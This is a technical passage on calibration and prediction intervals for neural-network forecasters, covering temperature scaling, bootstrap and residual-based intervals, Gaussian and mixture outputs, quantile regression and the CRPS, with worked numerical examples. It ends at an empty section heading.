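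Large networks make the problem worse. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by making the scores larger. On a dry day, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.41. Doubling them raises the probability of "dry" from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.14, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to 0.00005. The predicted category is the same each time. Similarly, a numerical network that fits every training point exactly ends up with an interval of zero width.

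### Overconfidence and its simplest correction

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-category tasks. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of newer, much deeper networks. They took the highest probability in each prediction as the network's confidence, and sorted the test predictions into 15 bins by confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

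$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 10 = 7$ percentage points.

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested on images and documents had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The highest values were on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, where a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old 5-layer design. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, although Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. Their training curves suggest a mechanism, in which a network keeps getting better at choosing categories late in training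 while its probabilities get worse. On CIFAR-100, the share of test images that the network got wrong fell from 29% to 27% late in training, while the cross-entropy on the same images rose.

The correction that worked best overall, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A developer keeps the weights fixed and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on data held out from training. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In the weather example, $T = 2$ lowers the probability of a dry day from 0.67 to 0.51. The ranking of the categories by probability never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

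| Data and network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Reuters news articles, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More elaborate corrections often did worse. One of them, matrix scaling, has about 10,000 adjustable constants when there are 100 categories. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out images used to set them and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%.

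Temperature scaling has much the same limits as a constant $\sigma$ for a numerical network. It corrects the average level of confidence, but a single $T$ can be too large for calm days and too small for stormy ones. It also relies on the held-out data resembling the data the network will be used on later.

### Confidence far from the training data

No choice of temperature helps with inputs that are extreme enough. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from units called ReLUs. The proof follows an input $x$ as a factor $\alpha$ scales it up:

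1. Each ReLU unit either passes its number on or, if the number is negative, outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so the input space splits into a finite number of regions with a separate linear formula in each.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line from the origin through $x$ must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
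3. In that last region, each score has the form $z_k = \alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ are fixed. The category with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. The softmax depends on the exponentials of these leads, so the top probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two categories have identical formulas in a region, a very mild condition for a trained network. With two categories and a lead of $0.5\alpha$, the top probability is 62% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$. Setting $T = 2$ only doubles the $\alpha$ needed to reach the same confidence.

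Hein and colleagues also tested this on random noise images, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Scaling up the noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to reach 99.9% confidence. The scaled images exceed the upper limit on pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to real pictures. The inputs to a river forecast are less constrained, since a flood can exceed anything on record.

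The same network was also overconfident on ordinary images. Its average confidence was 95% on its own test photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. Extra training on noise images, with a loss that rewarded equal probabilities for all categories, reduced confidence on the house numbers to 26%. But confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data, was still 76%. The extra training also raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3, so inputs had to be scaled further before the network became nearly certain, but it still did.

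### Are current classifiers still overconfident?

Newer classifiers can't be assumed to be overconfident. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated. But in the 2025 paper's own ImageNet tests, three more recent networks were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their probabilities implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% and 2.1% respectively, although it sometimes made calibration worse on severely distorted images.

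Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. It could come from the network designs, the very large pretraining datasets, or techniques that discourage extreme outputs. The ranking also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where both ConvNeXt and an older convolutional network were better calibrated than the transformers.

Other recent classifiers are still overconfident. *MUSE* (2026) describes a network that interprets millimetre-wave radio signals, and its classifiers were overconfident on all four datasets tested. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by 45–70%. In *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop others from copying a classifier through its outputs, the median top probability on CIFAR-10 was above 0.99999. High confidence is a fault only if errors are more common than it implies, but even one error among 5,000 predictions at that level would be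 surprising if the probabilities were accurate.

A developer therefore can't infer the direction of the error from a network's age or accuracy, and has to measure it on data similar to the data the network will be used on.

### Probabilities for future events

A language model is also a classifier. Its categories are words and word fragments, and its softmax gives the probability that each one comes next. But when someone asks for the chance of an event, the model usually writes a number such as "70%", which is part of the generated text and not the softmax probability of the event. Cross-entropy training on text does not ensure that such numbers are calibrated, so only comparing them with outcomes can show whether they are.

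Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the later questions, always giving the overall frequency of "yes" scored about 0.216, and four Claude models did only slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Three of the four had training data that ran past the start of this test period, so they may have seen some of the answers. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score, which suggests that such leaks don't explain the result.

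A forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a lower ECE does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score.

Calibration can be quite good when models have more information. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts for 1,367 events before the outcomes were known and found small calibration errors for many models. But each model received current market prices along with news reports, and prices are already a decent forecast. Web search alone may add little. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff, and web access improved the Brier score by only 0.023.

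Forecasts about a model's own abilities can be much worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. The estimates still contained some information, since the model had given a conjecture it settled a higher probability than one it didn't in about 71% of such pairs.

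Temperature scaling could not correct these estimates, because it moves a two-way probability towards or away from 50% but never across it, and all the estimates were 50% or higher. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to the score, so it can lower every estimate. A forecaster needs a record of earlier attempts and their outcomes to choose that constant.

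## Can past errors supply the missing error term?

A developer who still has a network's past data also has a record of its errors, the residuals. The simplest way to get intervals is to keep the trained network $f$ as it is, assume that future errors will resemble past ones, and simulate:

$$y_t = f(y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t$$

*Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calls such methods model-agnostic because they work with an existing forecaster without fundamentally changing its architecture or training loss.

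### Simulating the lynx

Hyndman, in *Prediction intervals for NNETAR models*, demonstrates the method on a famous series of yearly lynx numbers from Canada, using the forecast package for R. The network takes the last eight values, passes them through one hidden layer of four units, and returns a forecast for the next year. It has 41 weights, and $f$ is the average of 20 such networks. Hyndman fits them on a square-root scale so that errors have roughly the same size in high and low years. The simulation then runs much as it does for exponential smoothing:

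1. Feed the last eight observations into $f$ to get next year's forecast.
2. Draw an error and add it to the forecast. The error can come from a normal distribution with the variance of the residuals, or it can be a past residual picked at random.
3. Treat the sum as if it were next year's observation. Add it to the inputs and drop the oldest value.
4. Repeat until the horizon, which is 20 years in this example. The result is one sample path.
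5. Generate many paths (1,000 by default) and take the middle 95% of the simulated values for each year.

The residual variance is 98.11 on the transformed scale, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 in the square root of the count. The 95% interval for a one-year forecast is therefore about 480 to 1,710 when the forecast is 1,000 lynx, and about 2,030 to 4,160 when it is 3,000. Both intervals extend further above the forecast than below it because the errors are symmetric only on the square-root scale.

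Simulation is slow, so the package leaves it off by default and returns only a point forecast unless the user asks for intervals.

The simulated paths can also improve the point forecast, because they avoid the wrong mean that comes from feeding single forecasts back into a nonlinear network. Wu and Politis (2024), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Nonlinear Autoregressive Models*, prove that if the model is known, the average of the simulated values converges to the best forecast under squared error as the number of paths grows, and their median converges to the best forecast under absolute error.

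### How errors grow with the horizon

Suppose a network uses only the latest value, its errors have a standard deviation of 2, and its slope near the current forecast is 1.5. In other words, raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1.5. The first simulated value is the forecast plus $\varepsilon_1$. Feeding it back in gives approximately

$$y_2 \approx f(\hat{y}_1) + 1.5\,\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

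The two errors are independent, so the variance is $1.5^2 \times 4 + 4 = 13$ and the standard deviation is about 3.6. The 95% interval widens from ±3.9 at the first step to ±7.1 at the second. If the slope stays at 1.5, the standard deviation at the third step is 5.8.

With a slope of 0.5, the standard deviation is 2.24 at the second step and never exceeds 2.31, because each error fades as it passes through the network. In general, if $s$ is the slope and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single error,

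$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\,\bigl(1 + s^2 + s^4 + \dots + s^{2(h-1)}\bigr)$$

The slope of a real network changes with its inputs, so its prediction intervals can grow quickly in one phase of a cycle and stay almost constant in another. Simulation accounts for this automatically because each simulated path passes through the full network function rather than a straight-line approximation.

### Residuals that are too small

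Everything so far depends on the residuals being about as large as future errors. An overfitted network's residuals are smaller than its future errors, because its weights have adapted to the random errors in the training data as well as to the pattern. In the extreme case, a network that fits every training point has residuals of zero, so its interval has zero width.

A case from the 1990s shows how large the gap can be. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield trained small networks on monthly numbers of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1959, then forecast each month of 1960 one step ahead. The table compares two of their networks. The last column shows how many outcomes a 95% interval based on the residuals would contain if the forecast errors were normal with the standard deviation seen in 1960.

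| Network | Standard deviation of training residuals | Typical error in 1960 | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 weights, inputs from each of the last 13 months | 6,700 passengers | 30,600 passengers | 33% |
| 6 weights, inputs from 1, 12 and 13 months earlier | 10,200 passengers | 20,400 passengers | 67% |

Twelve months is a small test, and some of the gap may reflect the larger passenger numbers in 1960, since traffic was still rising. But that rise affected both networks, and the larger network's errors grew by a factor of 4.6 while the smaller one's only doubled. The residual figures in the table already include a correction for the number of weights, without which the larger network's figure would be just 4,700.

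Choosing a network by how well it fits the training data makes the problem worse. Faraway and Chatfield compared 13 networks on the original data using the Akaike information criterion, a common score that improves with a closer fit but includes a penalty for each weight. The 61-weight network scored best, which they found alarming. They preferred a criterion with a heavier penalty, under which the 6-weight network scored best.

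The forecast package comes with a warning that an overfitted network can have arbitrarily small residuals and misleadingly narrow intervals. Users can instead supply cross-validation errors, each of which comes from data that the network did not see in training.

### Errors from held-out data

Held-out errors can also replace the simulation. *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) examines a procedure that dates from 1971. A forecaster fits the model to a window of past data, say 30 observations, forecasts $h$ steps ahead and records the error. The forecaster then moves the window forward by one observation and repeats the process. Adding the lower and upper quantiles of these errors to the current point forecast gives the endpoints of the interval.

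Past forecast errors combine noise in the outcomes, error in the fitted weights and error from choosing the wrong model. They also reveal bias, so if past forecasts were usually too low, the interval moves up. The forecaster measures errors at each horizon directly and doesn't have to assume how one-step errors accumulate.

In one simulation, Lee and Scholtes added a constant bias of one standard deviation of the noise to an otherwise well-specified model. The usual 80% intervals, which assumed that the model was right, contained only 59% of outcomes one step ahead, while intervals from held-out errors contained 79%. When the model was right but the errors were skewed, the usual intervals were too wide one step ahead and contained 89% of outcomes, compared with 78% for intervals based directly on the quantiles of the held-out errors. These experiments used standard statistical models, not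 neural networks, but the proof that coverage becomes correct in large samples applies to any forecasting function with a fixed window.

The proof requires a window of fixed length and a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. With an expanding window, the early errors come from models fitted to little data, so they tend to be larger than the current model's errors.

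This method needs a lot of data and computing. A series of 120 observations with a window of 30 gives 90 one-step errors, and a 95% interval then runs from the third smallest error to the third largest. Each error also requires training a new model, which takes little computing for exponential smoothing but can take a lot for a deep network. The interval also has the same width whatever the current inputs are, like the one based on the final training loss.

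### A second network for the size of the error

The interval's width can vary if a second model predicts the size of the error from the inputs. In *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models*, Camporeale and Carè (2020) keep the original forecaster fixed and train a small network to output the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of a normal predictive distribution centred on its forecast. The forecaster can be a neural network, a physics simulation or anything else with a record of inputs and errors.

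Training the second network with the CRPS, the obvious loss, can produce badly calibrated intervals. For a single error $\varepsilon$, the CRPS is lowest when $\sigma = 1.2\,|\varepsilon|$. If the network were flexible enough to reach this value for every training example, a 60% interval would contain every training outcome and a 59% interval would contain none.

Camporeale and Carè therefore add a reliability score, RS, to the loss. They divide each error by its predicted standard deviation and measure how far the distribution of the results is from a standard normal distribution. The full accuracy-reliability cost is

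$$\mathrm{AR} = \beta\,\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}} + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{RS}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}}$ is the average CRPS and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts. The reliability score can't be used alone, because many different sets of standard deviations minimise it.

They tested the method on eight datasets, including house prices and concrete strength, and measured the largest gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Training with the new loss function instead of the CRPS alone reduced this gap on all eight. On the power plant data, with 9,568 examples, it fell from 12.5 to 2.6 percentage points. On the yacht data, the smallest dataset with 308 examples, it fell only from 26.0 to 19.5 points, so calibration was still poor.

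When Camporeale and Carè added the reliability score, the average CRPS on the test data was no worse on any of the eight datasets, even though they describe accuracy and reliability as competing goals. This suggests that the score's main benefit is to stop the second network from overfitting. With unlimited data the two goals should not conflict, because the true distribution has the best expected CRPS and is also calibrated.

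The method still assumes normal errors. Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues (2026) call this a strong assumption in *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions* and extend the method to skewed distributions. One such distribution joins halves of two normal curves with different widths. Suppose a river forecast is 50 centimetres, with a width parameter of 5 below the forecast and 15 above it. The 95% interval then runs from about 42 to 82 centimetres. A symmetric interval could not show that a flood is the main risk.

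A second network can't correct the forecast, so if $f$ is wrong for some inputs, it predicts a larger $\sigma$ there. If it is trained on the residuals of an overfitted forecaster, it will learn to predict errors that are too small.

### Retraining on simulated histories

Simulation from residuals also treats the trained weights as correct. The actual forecast error has two parts. If $f_0$ is the true function and $\hat f$ the trained network, then one step ahead

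$$y_{n+1} - \hat{y}_{n+1} = \varepsilon_{n+1} + \bigl[f_0(y_n, \dots) - \hat f(y_n, \dots)\bigr]$$

Hyndman's algorithm simulates the first part but not the second, the estimation error. Wu and Politis say this omission is why such intervals typically contain too few outcomes when data are limited. The bootstrap, a family of methods that resample data to measure the uncertainty of an estimate, can supply the missing part.

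Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks*, applies this idea to deep networks. A "pertinent" prediction interval is one that captures both parts of the error. Wu obtains it by treating the trained network as the truth and watching how well a retrained network can recover it:

1. Train $\hat f$ on the real series, and subtract the average from its residuals.
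2. Use $\hat f$ and randomly drawn residuals to simulate an artificial history as long as the real one.
3. Train a new network, $\hat f^*$, on the artificial history.
4. Put the real latest observations back as the starting point. Forecast from there with $\hat f^*$, and simulate an "actual" outcome with $\hat f$ and new random errors.
5. Record the outcome minus the forecast. Repeat the process many times, 1,000 in most of the experiments.
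6. Add the lower and upper quantiles of these differences to the real forecast.

The difference recorded in step 5 contains a random error and the gap between $\hat f$ and $\hat f^*$, which stands in for the unknown gap between $f_0$ and $\hat f$.

For the simpler interval, which omits the retraining, Wu proves that coverage converges to the stated level as the series gets longer:

$$P\bigl(y_{n+j} \in \text{interval} \mid \text{data}\bigr) \to 1-\alpha$$

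Here $1-\alpha$ is the stated coverage, such as 0.95, and $j$ is the horizon. The theorem assumes that the series is stationary and that the dependence between observations decays exponentially as they get further apart in time. The errors must be independent draws from one smooth distribution, and extreme values must be rare. The true function must be smooth, and the trained network's slopes must not grow too fast as the sample grows. The network must also be small relative to the sample, so the theorem doesn't cover networks large enough to fit every training point.

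For the pertinent interval, the suitably rescaled estimation error must also converge to a fixed distribution as the sample grows, and the artificial histories must reproduce that distribution. Wu shows that the artificial histories have the right long-run behaviour but has to assume that the limiting distribution exists. According to Wu, nobody has derived this distribution for deep networks trained on dependent data.

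Wu then compared the two intervals on simulated series from three models with 1, 5 and 10 lagged inputs. The table gives one-step-ahead coverage over 1,000 series per setting. The nominal coverage appears to be 95%, judging by the interval widths.

| True model | Observations | Without retraining | Pertinent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lag | 50 | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| 1 lag | 200 | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| 1 lag | 500 | 95.0% | 95.3% |
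| 5 lags | 50 | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| 5 lags | 200 | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| 5 lags | 500 | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| 10 lags | 50 | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| 10 lags | 200 | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| 10 lags | 500 | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Retraining usually improves coverage, but by no more than three percentage points. It doesn't explain why coverage falls between 50 and 200 observations in the 10-lag model. The interval widths and forecast errors suggest overfitting. At 200 observations, the simpler interval's width implied an error standard deviation of about 1.0, but forecast errors were typically 1.35. At 500 observations, both figures were about 1.2. However, to save computing time at 500 observations, Wu also halved the number of passes through the data and updated the weights less often within each pass. The recovery in coverage may therefore be due as much to lighter training as to the extra data.

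Wu and Politis had already proposed correcting for small residuals by refitting the model without each observation in turn and using the error in predicting that observation. Wu's algorithm for networks uses ordinary residuals instead. Using the leave-one-out errors would require training one more network per observation, in addition to the 1,000 that the bootstrap needs.

Coverage was lower on real data. Wu took seven yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition, trained on moving windows of 50 or 100 observations, and averaged coverage over the next five steps. With one lag and a window of 50, the pertinent intervals contained 91% of outcomes and the simpler ones 90%. With ten lags and a window of 100, these figures were 62% and 51%. The longer window gave lower coverage at every number of lags, the opposite of what one would expect if the theorem's assumptions held. Changes in the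 series over time or overfitting could explain this, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Stable errors and a correct network

Software now computes prediction intervals for many forecasting models, including neural ones, by resampling their residuals. *pintervals* (2026), which describes an R package for such intervals, states that for correct coverage the recorded errors must be representative of the process and roughly independent and identically distributed.

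Errors in time series are often not independent. In the example with a slope of 1.5, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive errors would raise the two-step standard deviation from 3.6 to 4.4. An interval that ignored the correlation would contain about 90% of outcomes instead of 95%. *tsbootstrap* (2026) warns that the ordinary bootstrap gives too little coverage on autoregressive data, and offers several methods that preserve dependence. One resamples blocks of consecutive values, which keeps most of the short-term correlation.

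Resampling in blocks doesn't help if the size of the errors changes after the record ends. If their standard deviation rises from 10 to 15, an interval of ±19.6 contains only 81% of outcomes. Conformal prediction also builds intervals from held-out errors. It can guarantee coverage without a correct error model, but its basic form still requires past and future errors to be interchangeable.

A wrong $f$ can make prediction intervals unnecessarily wide even when their coverage is right. Suppose a network's forecasts are 10 units too high in winter and 10 too low in summer, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. An interval based on a full year of held-out errors would be about ±18.2 and would contain 95% of outcomes in each season. Correcting the seasonal error would reduce this to ±9.8 with the same coverage.

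## Can the network be trained to output a distribution?

If a forecaster can retrain the network, the last layer can output the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a single number, while the rest of the network stays the same. The training loss can then score that distribution against the outcome. The spread of each forecast then depends on the input.

### A second output for the variance

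In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend described the simplest version in 1994. The network has two outputs, the mean $\mu(x)$ and the variance $\sigma^2(x)$ of a normal distribution. The training loss is again the negative log-likelihood. It reduces to squared error when $\sigma$ is constant, but here $\sigma$ varies with the input, so both terms matter. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one outcome is

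$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x)}$$

The first term penalises a wide distribution, and the second penalises an error that is large relative to that width. If a temperature forecast is wrong by 5 degrees, the loss is 3.8 for a predicted $\sigma$ of 2, 2.1 for a $\sigma$ of 5 and 3.0 for a $\sigma$ of 20. Over many similar inputs, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals their average squared error. At weather station B, where errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees in calm weather and 5 in storms, a well-trained network would give 95% intervals of ±3.9 and ±9.8 degrees, instead of ±7.5 every day.

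Nix and Weigend compute the variance as an exponential, which keeps it positive. They also give the variance output its own hidden layer, because in their experience the features that predict the mean were not enough to predict the variance.

They tested the network on artificial data with known, varying noise. About 94.6% of new outcomes fell within two predicted standard deviations of the mean, close to the 95.4% expected for a normal distribution. On measurements of a laser's intensity, this share was 94.9% for the training data but only 88.0% for new data.

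The laser data also show that the variance output measures model error as well as noise. The only known noise was rounding error of at most 0.5 units, yet the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 6.9. Most of the larger values must therefore come from places where the network fitted the laser's behaviour badly. Nix and Weigend say that their error estimates combine both sources. This is useful for a prediction interval, which should be wide wherever forecasts are poor, but it can prevent the network from improving those forecasts.

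### When a poor fit looks like noise

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained such a network on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and very little noise (standard deviation 0.01). Training with squared-error loss fitted the curve within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the network still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million updates and predicted a large standard deviation there.

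The cause is the gradient, which determines how strongly each training example changes the predicted mean:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^2(x)}$$

Suppose the network misses one point by 0.01 and another by 0.3. Under squared error, the gradient is proportional to the miss, so the second point has 30 times as much influence. If the network also outputs a variance, and $\sigma$ has adapted to equal the size of the miss at each point, each miss is divided by $\sigma^2$. The gradients are then $0.01/0.01^2 = 100$ and $0.3/0.3^2 = 3.3$, so the well-fitted point has 30 times as much influence as the badly fitted one. Training then improves the good fit further, which shrinks $\sigma$ there and increases the imbalance.

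The true curve still has the lowest expected loss, so the problem is in the training process. Nix and Weigend had already warned that the network could treat early errors as noise and then learn little from those examples. They trained the mean alone with squared error, then the variance alone on data held out from the first phase, and finally both together.

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy called β-NLL. It multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient for the mean becomes

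$$\frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}(x)}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ gives the same gradient for the mean as squared error. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two points in the example have equal influence.

They tested this on a simulated task called ObjectSlide, in which the network predicts how an object will move after an action. The original loss had largely ignored a group of difficult examples, which were the most important ones because they recorded physical interactions. The table shows the typical error of the predicted mean and the log-likelihood of new outcomes, where higher is better.

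| Training loss | Typical error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss ($\beta = 0$) | 0.0192 | 7.97 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.0064 | 9.28 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 1$ | 0.0074 | 6.58 |
| Student's t loss | 0.0155 | 11.30 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | no distribution |

Setting $\beta = 0.5$ cut the error by two-thirds. Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, gave a better log-likelihood but a much less accurate mean, so the best loss depends on what the forecast is for.

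The remedy worked less well on 12 standard regression datasets. Squared error gave point forecasts that were the best, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all 12, compared with seven for β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ and five for the Gaussian loss. Learning a variance can therefore still make the predicted mean less accurate.

### Outcomes with several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, whatever its variance. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, lets the network output a weighted sum of several normal distributions:

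$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \pi_k(x)\, N\bigl(y;\, \mu_k(x),\, \sigma_k^2(x)\bigr)$$

The weights $\pi_k(x)$ come from a softmax, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the observed outcome. As Bishop and Qazaz point out, Nix and Weigend's network is the special case with a single component.

If the meter at the earlier wind farm, which produces either 0 or 100 megawatts, adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the best single normal distribution has a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 50 and an average loss of 5.3, including the constant. A mixture of two equally weighted components at 0 and 100 has a loss of 2.8. But the central 95% interval of this mixture still runs from about −3 to 103 megawatts, so the user needs to see the two separate ranges, roughly −4 to 4 and 96 to 104, to benefit from the better distribution.

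In Bishop's example, a network predicts $t$ from $x$, where $x = t + 0.3\sin(2\pi t)$ plus a little noise. When $x$ is 0.5, $t$ could be close to 0.21, 0.50 or 0.79. A network trained with squared error fitted the middle of the range badly because it averaged the possible values. A mixture density network with three components output a distribution with all three peaks in the middle, and gave nearly all the weight to one component at the ends, where only one value of $t$ is possible.

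The developer must choose the number of components. In this example, five gave almost the same result as three, but Bishop knew in advance how many were needed. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any density, but learning a complicated shape takes a lot of data. Nix and Weigend gave this need for data as a reason for assuming a simple family of distributions.

### Quantiles and the pinball loss

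A forecaster who wants only the ends of an interval doesn't need a formula for the whole distribution. The $\tau$-quantile of an outcome is the value that it stays below with probability $\tau$, so a 95% interval runs from the 0.025-quantile to the 0.975-quantile. Quantile regression trains the network to output these values directly, using the pinball loss:

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

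For $\tau = 0.9$, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above $q$ and 0.1 for each unit it is below. Suppose ten deliveries took 21, 23, 25, 27, 29, 31, 33, 35, 38 and 48 minutes, and the estimate of the 0.9-quantile is 36 minutes. Raising the estimate by one minute adds 0.1 to the loss for each of the eight shorter deliveries and subtracts 0.9 for each of the two longer ones. The total loss changes by $0.8 - 1.8 = -1.0$, so the higher estimate is better. Between 38 and 48 minutes, nine deliveries are shorter and one is longer, so raising the estimate changes the loss by $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$. Above 48 minutes, every extra minute adds 1.0. The loss is therefore lowest between 38 and 48 minutes, where nine of the ten deliveries are below the estimate.

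The general proof repeats this calculation with probabilities. If $F(q)$ is the probability that the outcome is below $q$, the derivative of the expected loss is

$$(1-\tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr) = F(q) - \tau$$

which is zero when $F(q) = \tau$. Grillo, Han and Werpachowska (2022), in *Prediction interval for neural network models using weighted asymmetric loss functions*, stress that the result does not require any particular error distribution.

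They also point out that this proof covers each input separately, whereas training minimises the average loss over all inputs. For most networks, minimising the average guarantees only that the right share of outcomes falls below the quantile overall. For example, a network that ignored the weather at station B could put its 0.975-quantile 8.2 degrees above the forecast every day. Outcomes would exceed it on 5% of stormy days and almost no calm days, which gives the correct 2.5% over all days. Grillo and colleagues argue that a very flexible network should get the quantile right for each input, but their arguments are heuristic.

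Quantiles can also cross. If the network computes each one separately, nothing stops the lower limit from ending up above the median. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2019), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, fix this in the output layer. If the raw outputs for the lower limit, median and upper limit are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the network returns

$$l = z_1, \qquad m = l + \max(0, z_2 - l), \qquad u = m + \max(0, z_3 - m)$$

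Raw outputs of 18, 17 and 24 become 18, 18 and 24. The limits are in the right order, but they may still be too high or too low. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* that their quantile-based intervals have no theoretical guarantee of coverage, so they adjust the intervals using held-out data.

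### The CRPS as a training loss

The CRPS, the score for whole predictive distributions, is the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles and doubled:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y, q_\tau)\,d\tau$$

For a point forecast of 100 and an outcome of 107, the pinball loss at quantile level $\tau$ is $7\tau$. Its average over all levels is 3.5, and doubling that gives the same CRPS of 7 as before. Training a network on many evenly spaced quantiles is therefore close to training it on the CRPS.

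Extreme outcomes influence the CRPS less than the log-likelihood, which is one reason to use it instead. If the forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 10, a miss of 60 makes the squared-error term in the Gaussian loss 36 times as large as a miss of 10 does, but the CRPS only nine times as large. The CRPS also works for distributions that have no density. In *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster*, Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues (2023) use such a distribution in their method, DeepNPTS. Their network assigns a probability to each recent time step, and the forecast is a random draw from the values observed at those steps. They train it with a discrete version of the CRPS.

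DeepNPTS can't produce an absurd value, which makes it a safe fallback when other models fail, but it can't forecast a flood higher than any in its recent data. Rangapuram and colleagues also describe a more flexible design, in which the network outputs the slopes and joints of a rising curve made of straight segments. This curve gives a value for every quantile, and because the curve never falls, the quantiles can't cross.

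Switching to the CRPS does not prevent overfitting. If a network can fit each training example separately, it can reduce both losses by shrinking the width of its predicted distributions towards zero. The CRPS can fall no lower than zero, while the Gaussian loss falls without limit.

### Chaining steps into sample paths

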